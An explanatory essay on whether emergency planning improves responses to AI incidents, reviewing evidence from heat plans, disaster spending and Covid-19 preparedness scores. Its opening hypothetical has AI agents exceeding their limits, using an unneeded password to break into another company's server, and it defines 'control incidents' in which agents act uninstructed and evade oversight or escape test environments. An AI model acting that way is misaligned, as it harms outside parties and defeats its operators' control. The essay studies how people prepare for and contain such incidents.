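# Does emergency preparedness planning improve the response to AI incidents?

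## What is emergency planning, and how would we know that it works?

Emergency planning is how an organisation decides in advance who will take charge in an emergency, what they may do, whom they must tell and what they will need. Hospitals, fire services and power stations have done it for decades. Governments and AI developers now do it for AI incidents, which are events where an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or nearly does. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the case for planning from the US government's AI Action Plan, which is that AI systems may fail and prudent planning can keep the damage to critical services small.

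Suppose a developer learns at two in the morning that some of its AI agents are acting outside their limits. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) The agents have found a password they did not need and are using it to enter another company's server. How well the next few hours go may depend on a document that names the person to wake. It could equally depend on whether that person answers the phone, knows how to stop the agents, feels free to do it without asking a director, and has a number to call at the other company.

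The usual word for being ready, "preparedness", runs four of these things together:

- The emergency plan, or contingency plan, is a document. Its authors set down in advance who does what in a given kind of emergency.
- The planning process is the work of making and revising that document, including the meetings, the risk assessment and the arguments over roles.
- Relationships are the acquaintance and trust between the people who will have to act together, some of whom work for other organisations.
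- Prepared capacity is whatever is in place before the emergency and usable at once: people on call, tools, authority, money, backups.

The developer could have any one of these without the others. It might have a plan that a consultant wrote and no engineer has opened. Its engineers might have spent months working through what could go wrong, and learned a lot, without writing down the result or building anything. The night engineer might know the other company's head of security from an old job and be able to reach them in a minute, but have no way to stop the agents. Or the company might have a working off switch and an engineer with authority to press it, but never have discussed when to press it or whom to tell afterwards.

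Reviews of real emergencies often find that the problems lay outside the written plan. *Are we prepared?*, a paper on indicators for public health emergencies, lists the gaps found after Canada's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease: a lack of spare capacity, slow access to laboratory tests, and weak links between public health agencies and the health care system. A better-written plan might have drawn attention to all of these gaps, but it would not by itself have closed them.

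### AI incidents, control incidents and near misses

Definitions of an AI incident vary in breadth. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, defines one as any event in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. Raunak and Cihon propose two working categories. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data. The second is harm from misuse or malfunction, such as when a criminal gets a model's help with a bioweapon or a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. The second category requires that harm has happened, while Brennen also includes harm that could have happened. Two organisations using different definitions could therefore report quite different numbers of incidents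 for the same year.

In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents from the public media, summarised by Brennen, classed 95% as unintentional. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before AI agents were widely used, and the press misses many incidents, so the share may be different today. The figure is still a reason to doubt that a plan for repelling hackers would be enough for AI incidents in general.

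The developer at two in the morning is facing what US agencies have, since October 2026, called a control incident. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.) In a control incident, AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so breach the policies or safeguards, including implicit policies, that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. Instructions from adversaries also count as instructions, so if an agent obeys a command that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies don't regard that action as the primary cause of a control incident.

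This definition doesn't require harm to outsiders, so agents that break out of a test environment have caused a control incident even if they touch nobody else's property. In safety work generally, a near miss is an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. For agents, NIST, NSA and CISA apply the term to an earlier stage, an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent finding an open route out of its test environment and not using it would presumably qualify.

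A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, the kind for which most technology companies already have plans. NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from US law. It is roughly an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security policy. The system is the target of such an event, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An incident can be both, as in the example, where the agents have broken into somebody's server. But an agent that moves machinery, writes to strangers or makes payments without permission may not have attacked any computer. Security teams practise keeping intruders out, but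 in a control incident they have to stop something that is running on the company's own machines, quite possibly with access the company gave it.

### The stages of a response

Incident response means detecting an incident, limiting it, repairing the damage, informing those affected and learning from it. NIST's 2012 guide divided this work into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle in 2025 because it suited a time when incidents were rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they recommend sharing lessons as soon as they are learned. For AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA use five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

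In the developer's case, detection includes the alert and the judgement that it is real. In the response, the company needs both to gather evidence of what the agents are doing and to stop them, and these aims can conflict. Brennen says a policy should address in advance whether to watch a misbehaving system or cut it off. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by cutting access or shutting the system down. Recovery begins with checking that the containment holds before any agent resumes work. Reporting includes informing the other company, the government and sometimes the public.

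Much of the response has to happen before anyone understands the cause. Brennen notes that finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, stating what to do with the system in the meantime. Organisations also need to settle early who has the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues observe that most incident policies state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They acknowledge that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, but advise organisations to consider writing them for the most common incidents, and to maintain them for important operations that may be needed urgently in an emergency.

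It is unsettled how well the general guidance fits AI. In an abstract for a talk at a May workshop, Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent (NIST, 2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of the general guide among future work.

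### Outputs, performance and outcomes

To say that planning "works" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

| Measure | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Preparatory work done | A plan exists; staff held an exercise in the spring |
| Performance | How well people carry out the response | Minutes taken to detect the breach, decide and contain it |
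| Outcomes | Harm avoided | The other company lost no data |

Outputs are the easiest to count and the weakest evidence. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, a report for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2008) points out that two places may both have a plan, even though one prepared it carefully and the other wrote it to satisfy a requirement and never looked at it again. The report also cites a check on 19 local health departments in the United States. Eighteen said they had a process for receiving and answering urgent calls at any hour, but only two consistently met the standard in operational tests. Nearly all of the departments would have passed a survey of outputs. They were a convenience sample, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

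Jackson's proposal is to ask how reliable a response is. In the RAND paper's example, a city plans to evacuate an apartment building with one bus. If the bus has a 20% chance of breaking down, the plan can be at most 80% reliable, however well its authors wrote it, because other things can also go wrong. The reasoning extends to a chain of steps. Where every step must succeed and failures are independent, the chance that the whole response succeeds is the product of the chances of the steps:

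P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the developer's response needs four steps: the alarm sounds, somebody sees it, that person decides to act, and the off switch reaches every agent. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the response works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Adding a second, independent and equally reliable way to reach somebody awake would raise the chance that somebody sees the alarm to 99%, and the chance that the whole response works to about 72%. These figures are invented, but they show why a plan can look sound at every step and still fail about one time in three. They also suggest where to spend money, which we couldn't learn by asking only whether a plan exists.

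Because real emergencies are scarce, performance figures mostly come from exercises. In an exercise, people rehearse a response, either by discussing it around a table (a tabletop exercise) or by carrying out the steps (a drill). Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, drew on more than seventy public health exercises that they had designed and evaluated. They found little research on whether results from exercises support conclusions about the real response system. Experts they convened agreed, for instance, that decisions differ when senior people don't attend. The RAND paper also notes a problem of scale, since moving 50 people with one bus does not show that a city can move a thousand times as many.

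Speed, the most natural measure of performance, also has to be interpreted carefully. A faster response is usually better in a fire, but not in every emergency, and the benefit depends on how quickly the rest of the response can follow. A developer that shut everything down within a minute but lost the record of what its agents had done might be worse off the next morning than one that took five minutes and kept it.

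### Why outcomes are hard to measure

People most want to know how much harm a plan prevents, but hardly anyone can observe this. A hospital can compare death rates after surgery because it performs the same operations repeatedly. Serious public health emergencies are infrequent and depend heavily on their circumstances, which is why Stoto, Reno and colleagues (2023), in *The European experience with testing and surveillance*, regard the usual statistical methods as unavailable. As a rough calculation, if a good plan halved the chance that a serious incident does lasting damage, from 40% to 20%, a researcher would need about 80 comparable incidents at developers with such a plan and another 80 at developers without one to detect even this large benefit by the ordinary standards of a clinical trial.

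Comparable incidents are also hard to find. A leaked model, a chatbot that harms its users and a group of agents operating on the internet without human control require different skills, so a plan that shortens the response to one may be useless for another.

Even with data on many incidents, the effect of a plan would be hard to measure. That effect is the harm that would have occurred without the plan minus the harm that occurred with it, and researchers can't observe both for the same emergency. They have to compare different organisations instead, and these comparisons can be confounded, meaning that planning and better responses may appear causally linked only because a third factor causes both. For example, rich, well-run organisations tend to write plans, but they would probably respond better even without them. Plans can also look less effective than they are if the organisations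 that face the worst hazards plan the most and still suffer the most harm.

Covid-19 was an unusually large test of preparedness. *A narrative literature review*, written for Ireland's framework on health threats, reports that markers of preparedness, such as measured capacities, did not correlate with outcomes in the pandemic. Preparation may have done little, the markers may have measured the wrong things, or politics and public trust may have outweighed the effects of preparation.

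Some of the missing evidence exists but is kept private. Savoia and colleagues report that many agencies do not share data from their exercises because they fear public criticism, and that the agencies that do share data rarely use the same measures. AI developers have the same reason to withhold data, and competition gives them another. Near misses can partly make up for the shortage, because they should be more common than serious incidents and each one tests detection and judgement. They provide much less evidence about recovery from real damage.

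### Four views of planning

Some people are confident that emergency plans save lives and time. They can quote the 9/11 Commission, whose line "Emergency response is a product of preparedness" opens a planning guide at SecurityInfoWatch. But it is unclear from that line which part of preparedness improves the response.

Clarke takes the opposite view in *Mission Improbable*, arguing that plans for the worst disasters are mostly symbols of control, "fantasy documents" with no chance of success. The book's cases include the oil industry's plans for cleaning up oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there.

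President Eisenhower said in 1957, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." His reason, in the longer passage quoted in Joint Force Quarterly, was that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned.

According to the last view, capacity matters most. Stoto and colleagues provide some support for this from the first year of Covid-19, when how far five European countries could expand testing depended partly on the laboratories, supplies and staff they already had.

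These views predict different things. If Clarke is right, organisations with plans should do no better than equally rich and competent organisations without them. If Eisenhower is right, people who took part in the planning should do better than colleagues who were only given the plan. If capacity is what counts, then among organisations with similar staff, tools and authority to use them, having a plan should make very little difference.

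## What do studies of disaster planning show?

Decades of research on disasters have not shown which of these four views is right. Most publications describe a disaster or give advice, and few compare what happened with a plan to what would have happened without one. The best of these comparisons concern heatwaves and government spending, and they provide some evidence that planning helps.

### A large literature with few tests

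*Where is the evidence for emergency planning* (Challen, Lee and colleagues, 2012) is a scoping review, which maps the research in a field without judging the quality of each study. The reviewers searched nine databases for work on health emergencies published between January 1990 and October 2010, screened 2,940 titles and abstracts, and judged 1,545 publications relevant or possibly relevant.

| Type of publication | Number |
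|---|---|
| Commentary or editorial | 422 |
| Report of an event | 371 |
| Expert guidance | 122 |
| Survey | 118 |
| Educational article | 75 |
| Modelling | 73 |
| Narrative review | 51 |
| Systematic review | 11 |
| Randomised trial | 2 |
| Other | 300 |

Just over half of the publications that Challen and colleagues reviewed are commentaries and event reports. Systematic reviews and randomised trials, the designs that medicine trusts most, are rare. A systematic review gathers all the studies of one question by a stated method. A randomised trial decides by lot who receives a treatment, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Challen and colleagues classed four of the systematic reviews, and neither of the two trials, as dealing with emergency planning itself.

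Event reports can show how a response broke down. After the London bombings of July 2005, the coroner raised concerns about the ambulance service's planning for communications and its ability to set up a control room. But a report on one emergency can't show how the same emergency would have gone with a different plan, or with none. Comparing hundreds of reports might help, if they covered the same things. Challen and colleagues found the reporting too uneven for that, and saw little sign that anyone had made full use of the reports.

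The evidence is thinnest where disasters are most common. Lee, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Disaster management in low- and middle-income countries*, examined the 178 articles in the same collection that came from such countries. Among them were 80 event reports, one systematic review and no trials. Only 29% covered preparedness, against 61% of the articles from rich countries. Yet about four-fifths of the disasters in the international database that Challen and colleagues used for comparison happened in low- and middle-income countries. (Their search left out much of the research from poorer countries on purpose, because they were working for British planners, so more exists than these numbers suggest.)

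The evidence had improved only a little by the end of the next decade. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess the evidence for what public health agencies do in emergencies. The scoping review for the National Academies' *Evidence-Based Practice for Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2020) covered 1,692 articles from 2001 to 2019. After the reviewers excluded commentaries and literature reviews, 1,106 remained, of which 95 measured the effect of a particular practice. Many of the American studies among the 95 tested people before and after a training course. Only three concerned the coordination of emergency operations, the part of public health work closest to running an incident response. Most of the research in the field took place outside real disasters.

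The committee also reviewed four practices in depth. It found enough evidence to recommend, with conditions, quarantine, electronic alerts to health professionals, and training for community organisations that serve people at particular risk. The fourth practice was opening an emergency operations centre, where leaders coordinate the response. Case reports suggested that these centres probably help, but the committee judged the evidence insufficient to recommend them, partly because they have been standard for so long that researchers study how to run one rather than whether to have one. The National Academies described the whole field as resting on "longstanding rather than evidence-based practice".

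Funding explains some of this. The US government spent between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion a year on developing drugs, vaccines and other medical countermeasures for emergencies. By one estimate that the National Academies cite, research on how to distribute them received a little over $100,000 in ten years. Funding also tends to arrive after a disaster and then run out, so the field must keep rebuilding its research teams.

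Hospitals keep patient records that could show whether preparedness improves outcomes, but much of the research only rates how prepared hospitals are. *Learning from the past* (Singh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that assessed 2,033 hospitals in 21 countries, mostly with checklists from the World Health Organization. Among the 1,461 hospitals for which studies reported a level of preparedness, 10% rated high, 67% moderate and 23% low. These ratings describe buildings, equipment, plans and training, so they don't show whether patients at the highly rated hospitals did better in a disaster. Singh and colleagues were looking for assessments of readiness and excluded studies of a single kind of disaster, so there may well be studies of outcomes that they didn't include.

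### How a useless plan can look useful

Even if somebody did collect outcomes, confounding could make a useless plan look good. The following example is invented.

In a hypothetical study of 200 organisations after a disaster, 100 are rich and 100 are poor. Of the rich organisations, 80 have a plan, compared with 20 of the poor ones. The plans have no effect on recovery in this example, because 70% of the rich organisations and 30% of the poor ones recover within a day whether they have a plan or not.

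| | With a plan | Of these, recovered within a day | Without a plan | Of these, recovered within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Poor | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

A researcher who looks only at the bottom row would see that organisations with plans recover in 62% of cases and those without plans in 38%. This gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from differences in wealth.

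Confounding also distorts the estimate when plans do help. Suppose a plan raises an organisation's chance of a quick recovery by 10 points, to 80% for the rich and 40% for the poor. Then 72% of organisations with plans recover quickly (64 rich and 8 poor), and the gap between those with and without plans grows to 34 points, so the researcher would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

Comparing rich organisations with rich ones, and poor with poor, gives the right answer in both cases. This works here because wealth is the only thing that differs and the researcher has measured it. Real organisations also differ in how good their managers are, how long their staff stay and how seriously they take safety, which are much harder to measure. One remedy, used by the two strongest studies of preparedness, is to follow the same organisation or place over time, so that anything permanent about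 it cancels out.

### Heat plans and deaths

Many governments now have plans for heatwaves. They issue a warning when the heat passes a set threshold, and in the fuller plans the warning also triggers other measures to protect people's health. Heatwaves are easier to study than most emergencies because they return often, affect many cities at once and cause deaths that show up in daily statistics.

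Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, used daily deaths and temperatures from 102 locations in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019. They first estimated how steeply deaths rose with summer temperatures in each place and each three-year period. They then tested whether the rise became less steep once a country had a plan, after allowing for long-term trends in each region and differences between cities, and calculated how many more people would have died on the hottest 5% of summer days without the plans.

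They estimated that the plans had cut deaths from extreme heat by about 25% (95% confidence interval 20% to 32%), avoiding some 14,500 deaths across all the locations. When they left out the summer of 2003, the estimate fell to 15% (4% to 24%). The lower figure may be safer. The 2003 heatwave was so deadly that it prompted many of the plans, and families, doctors and care homes probably also took heat more seriously afterwards, with or without instructions from the government.

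Urban and colleagues describe an older study of nine European cities that shows how before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. The risk of dying from heat fell after 2003 in Rome and Paris, which had introduced plans, but also in Athens, which had not. Budapest, Valencia and London introduced plans and saw no significant fall. Someone who had studied only Rome and Paris might have credited the plans with all of the improvement.

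Reviews of heat plans disagree, perhaps because the studies they cover used different methods. The systematic review *Evaluation of community-based heat adaptation interventions* includes 12 before-and-after studies of national programmes, and reports that deaths or the risk of death fell. Dwyer, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluations of heat action plans*, reviewed 11 evaluations published since 2012, some of which did more to separate the plan's effect from other changes. Ten looked at deaths, and only one found an overall reduction that the plan might explain. These results don't necessarily contradict Urban and colleagues, since a study of one city could easily miss a reduction of 15% or 25% that becomes visible across a hundred cities.

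Urban and colleagues also scored each national plan on the actions it contained, and found no clear difference in effect between basic and advanced plans. Some basic plans, such as Sweden's and Poland's, were warning systems with no follow-up actions. Warnings may provide most of the benefit by giving people time to change what they do. Or perhaps cities did not carry out most of the extra actions in their national plans; the researchers could not check. The researchers may also have attributed improvements to the plans that had other causes, such as the spread of air conditioning, which they did not measure directly.

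Even at 15%, this is good evidence that emergency plans can save lives. But heatwaves are close to the best case for planning, because forecasters usually see them coming days ahead, the danger is much the same each time, and the useful actions are well known. A developer whose AI agents suddenly escape containment has none of these advantages.

### What money for preparedness buys

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward presidents for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand. To show what this costs the country, they estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevents.

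The researchers combined federal spending records for the 3,141 US counties with a database of property and crop damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief. For each county, the researchers related the damage in one election cycle to preparedness spending in the previous two. They compared each county with itself at other times and controlled for nationwide changes.

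Preparedness spending is higher in places that have recently had a disaster, and damage there tends to fall back to normal anyway, so the spending would seem to work even if it did nothing. Controlling for earlier damage and relief reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth.

In the version they used to calculate the return, 1% more preparedness spending reduced later damage by 0.105%. The rest is arithmetic:

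- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so a reduction of 0.105% saves about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more costs $6.7 million.
- Each extra dollar therefore prevents about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

Assuming an interest rate of 4% and that preparedness loses 6% of its value each year, Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it brings about $15 in total benefits. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range around the $7.37, from roughly $1.60 to $13. They also note that their estimate is an average, and the next project may be worth less than the ones the government has already chosen.

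Other studies also find benefits, but smaller ones. *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber) found that a 1% increase in annual federal spending on reducing risks and giving warnings before hurricanes cut damage by 0.21%. *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021) reports that American studies of this kind, including Healy and Malhotra's, find savings of $1.15 to $7 per dollar spent.

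These figures do not measure the return on emergency planning alone, because much of what Healy and Malhotra count as preparedness is physical protection, such as flood control works, defences against beach erosion and grants to reduce flood damage to buildings. A flood wall holds back water whether or not anyone has written a plan. Spending of this kind bought prepared capacity or made the emergency smaller.

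The researchers looked separately at spending meant to improve the response, which included firefighter training, grants for local emergency management and contingency planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They detected no effect on damage, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit even larger than the average for all preparedness spending. Damage to property and crops is also a poor test of a response plan, because an evacuation can save lives without reducing that damage. And the cost of a plan is a poor guide to its quality, since an expensive plan may go unread.

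### What to conclude from weak evidence

The shortage of trials is not evidence that plans fail. A lack of evidence for a benefit should lower our confidence in a plan only if somebody ran a study that would probably have found one. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the odds that the plan works fall to about a fifth of what they were (0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21). Nobody has run such a study for most of emergency planning, so the lack of a result leaves the odds unchanged. The National Academies make the same point about emergency operations centres, writing that insufficient evidence "does not mean that the practice does not work".

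The shortage does not support the case for planning either. More than a thousand publications describe emergencies and recommend plans, but they do not show that plans work, especially if they took their recommendations from one another.

This matters more for measures that take more work. Nobody needs a trial before writing down the phone number of another company's security team, because doing so takes little effort and the number is obviously useful. But ten engineers who spend months on a long plan could have built a better off switch instead, and disaster research provides no good estimate of which would prevent more harm.

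Better evidence is possible but hard to collect. Challen and colleagues thought randomised trials impractical except in narrow areas, such as brief psychological help for survivors. Lee and colleagues point out that a disaster leaves little time or money for research and no way to control the conditions. The National Academies are somewhat more hopeful, and suggest designing trials in advance, so that researchers can start as soon as an emergency begins, and using random assignment in simulations and exercises. An AI developer could run a randomised exercise now by putting a few dozen on-call teams through the same simulated control incident, randomly choosing which teams receive the written plan, and measuring how long each team takes to stop the agents.

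## Did better-prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

Researchers had scored countries' preparedness just before Covid-19 forced almost every government to use its preparations within the same few months. Countries with higher scores may have had fewer deaths, after adjustment for age and under-reporting. But the link is not robust, and wealth and good government could explain much of it.

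### What the scores measured

The best-known scores come from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit first published in October 2019. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The assessors used 140 questions, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories, and relied only on public information, according to the Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*.

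Countries therefore earned points largely for laws, published plans and reported capacities. Rating AI developers by their published safety policies would have the same problem.

One of the six categories, "risk environment", covers conditions such as how effective the government is, how unequal the society is and how much confidence people have in their leaders. These conditions may matter a great deal in a pandemic, but they aren't emergency preparations.

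The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands ranked highest for preparedness in 2019, according to a summary in Chanakya Mandal's *Global Health Security Index*. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, points out that the United States went on to have a Covid-19 death rate more than twice the global average, while Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway ranked lower and fared better. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a weak positive correlation (0.31) across countries between these scores and reported deaths per million people up to July 2020, which means the better-prepared countries seemed to be doing slightly worse.

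### Two large studies

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. Because a country can't quickly change its age structure, altitude or income, they first estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average in these and several other respects. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in the share of infected people who died.

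They then tested whether various scores predicted the adjusted figures. The Global Health Security Index did not predict them, and neither did the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The parts of each score that dealt with detection or response also failed to predict them. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores and low adjusted rates of infection and death.

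Trust was a better predictor. Countries where more people trusted the government, or trusted each other, had fewer infections, though infected people there were no less likely to die. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. But Bollyky and colleagues did not design the study to identify causes. Countries with low trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and the background factors left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

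A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about preparedness. They studied 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and used excess deaths, which are the deaths above the number expected in normal times. To allow for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the US rate

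A country with 2,000 excess deaths has a ratio of 0.5 if American death rates would have produced 4,000 there. The world average was 1.79. After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries scoring five points higher on the index had ratios 0.21 lower on average. Three of the researchers worked at NTI, which helped to create the index.

They also tested the parts of the index one at a time, which bears more directly on whether plans help.

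| What the index scored | Change in mortality ratio for 5 more points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| National plan for health emergencies | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Exercises to test response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.06 | −0.16 to 0.04 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |

All of these estimates point towards fewer deaths, but only the one for government effectiveness is clearly different from zero. The ranges for plans, exercises and hospital capacity overlap too much to show which of them matters most.

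Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 such tests. With so many, a few links will look meaningful by luck, so they counted a link only if the probability of seeing one that strong by chance was below 0.0009. Government effectiveness met this threshold easily. The overall index score narrowly missed it, at 0.0015 after adjusting for income.

### Why the studies disagree

The usual explanation is that early studies relied on incomplete death counts. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that rich countries recorded about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Both differences make well-prepared countries' results look worse than they were. In the 2023 study,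 the correlation between index scores and excess deaths went from 0.11 before adjusting for age to −0.39 after.

This explains why the early studies went wrong, but not why Bollyky and colleagues found no link, since they had also adjusted for age and missing deaths. Both teams also took their estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. They probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by deaths per infection. If good preparation cut each of these by 10%, deaths would fall by 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A study of total deaths could detect that fall even if a study that looked at infections and deaths per infection separately missed both 10% falls. Excess deaths also include people who never caught the virus but died because hospitals were overwhelmed.

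The two teams also handled income differently, which may matter more. Bollyky and colleagues first removed the effect of income, then tested whether preparedness scores predicted what was left. Because rich countries tend to have high scores, this procedure attributes some of the effect of preparedness to income. In the simplest case, if differences in income account for half of the variation in scores, the estimated effect of preparedness will be only half of the real effect.

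The 2023 study may have the opposite fault of adjusting too little for income. Ledesma and colleagues appear to have entered income in plain dollars, which treats an extra $1,000 per person as equally important in Burundi and in Norway. If the money matters more in poorer countries, some of the benefit of wealth is credited to the index score. Several of the Lancet researchers, including Dieleman and Bollyky, objected in a 2024 letter that such studies must account properly for national income. A 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling of income as equally important in every country. A country with a 10% higher index score still had a 16% lower death rate 100 days into its epidemic. By 300 days the difference was 10% and borderline statistically significant.

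The death figures are a more serious source of doubt, because many countries don't register most deaths and researchers have to estimate them with statistical models. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced the Seattle institute's estimates with those of WHO or The Economist, the link between the index and deaths disappeared, and only the link between the risk environment and deaths remained. A real effect of preparedness should not depend so heavily on which estimates researchers use.

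### Later evidence

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated islands from other countries because islands can close their borders more easily. Islands had a much lower average death rate, whatever their scores (59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere). Among the other countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, even after the researchers controlled for income and corruption. They calculate that a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people would have had about 27 fewer if its score had been 10 points higher. But their death figures come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which the Seattle institute also leads, so the paper doesn't show whether the link would hold with a different count of deaths.

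Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of that problem by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers compared advanced economies only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Confounding by wealth would produce this pattern, but so could the small size of each group, because a modest benefit is hard to detect in a few dozen countries.

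*Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) followed the same 191 countries over time, as the large study of European heat plans did with its cities. According to Boyd and colleagues’ summary, higher preparedness scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. Keeping ordinary health care going is a benefit of preparedness, but this result doesn't show whether better-prepared countries had fewer Covid-19 deaths.

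The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) concludes that the index failed to predict readiness in key rich countries and undervalued it in some poorer ones. That seems fair. The index probably helps predict how a country will cope, but much of its predictive value may come from information about wealth and government that was available without asking about plans.

### Britain's influenza plan

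Britain came second in the 2019 ranking, but the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived, according to the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024. The strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The Inquiry found that it was outdated and hard to adapt.

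In October 2016, the British government rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency bodies took part. The official report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. It also found that social care and other services could not handle the expected number of patients.

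Some useful work followed, including draft emergency legislation that officials later used for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and most of Cygnus's 22 recommendations were still unfinished when the pandemic began. The exercise succeeded as a test because it found real weaknesses more than three years before they mattered, but the government didn't follow up adequately.

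Even a complete follow-up to Cygnus might have left a large gap, because the exercise simulated influenza, the disease the strategy already assumed. A smaller exercise that February, called Alice, dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. Its participants asked for options on quarantining people who had been in contact with a patient, and for a briefing on South Korea's recent MERS outbreak.

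### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East. The disease spread through crowded hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The public blamed the government for reacting slowly and for withholding the names of affected hospitals.

The government then passed legislation that let health officials use phone location and bank card records to trace infected people during an outbreak. Regulators gained the power to approve a diagnostic test quickly in an emergency, so that private laboratories could use it. The national disease control agency hired more outbreak investigators, opened a 24-hour emergency operations centre, and got a higher-ranking director.

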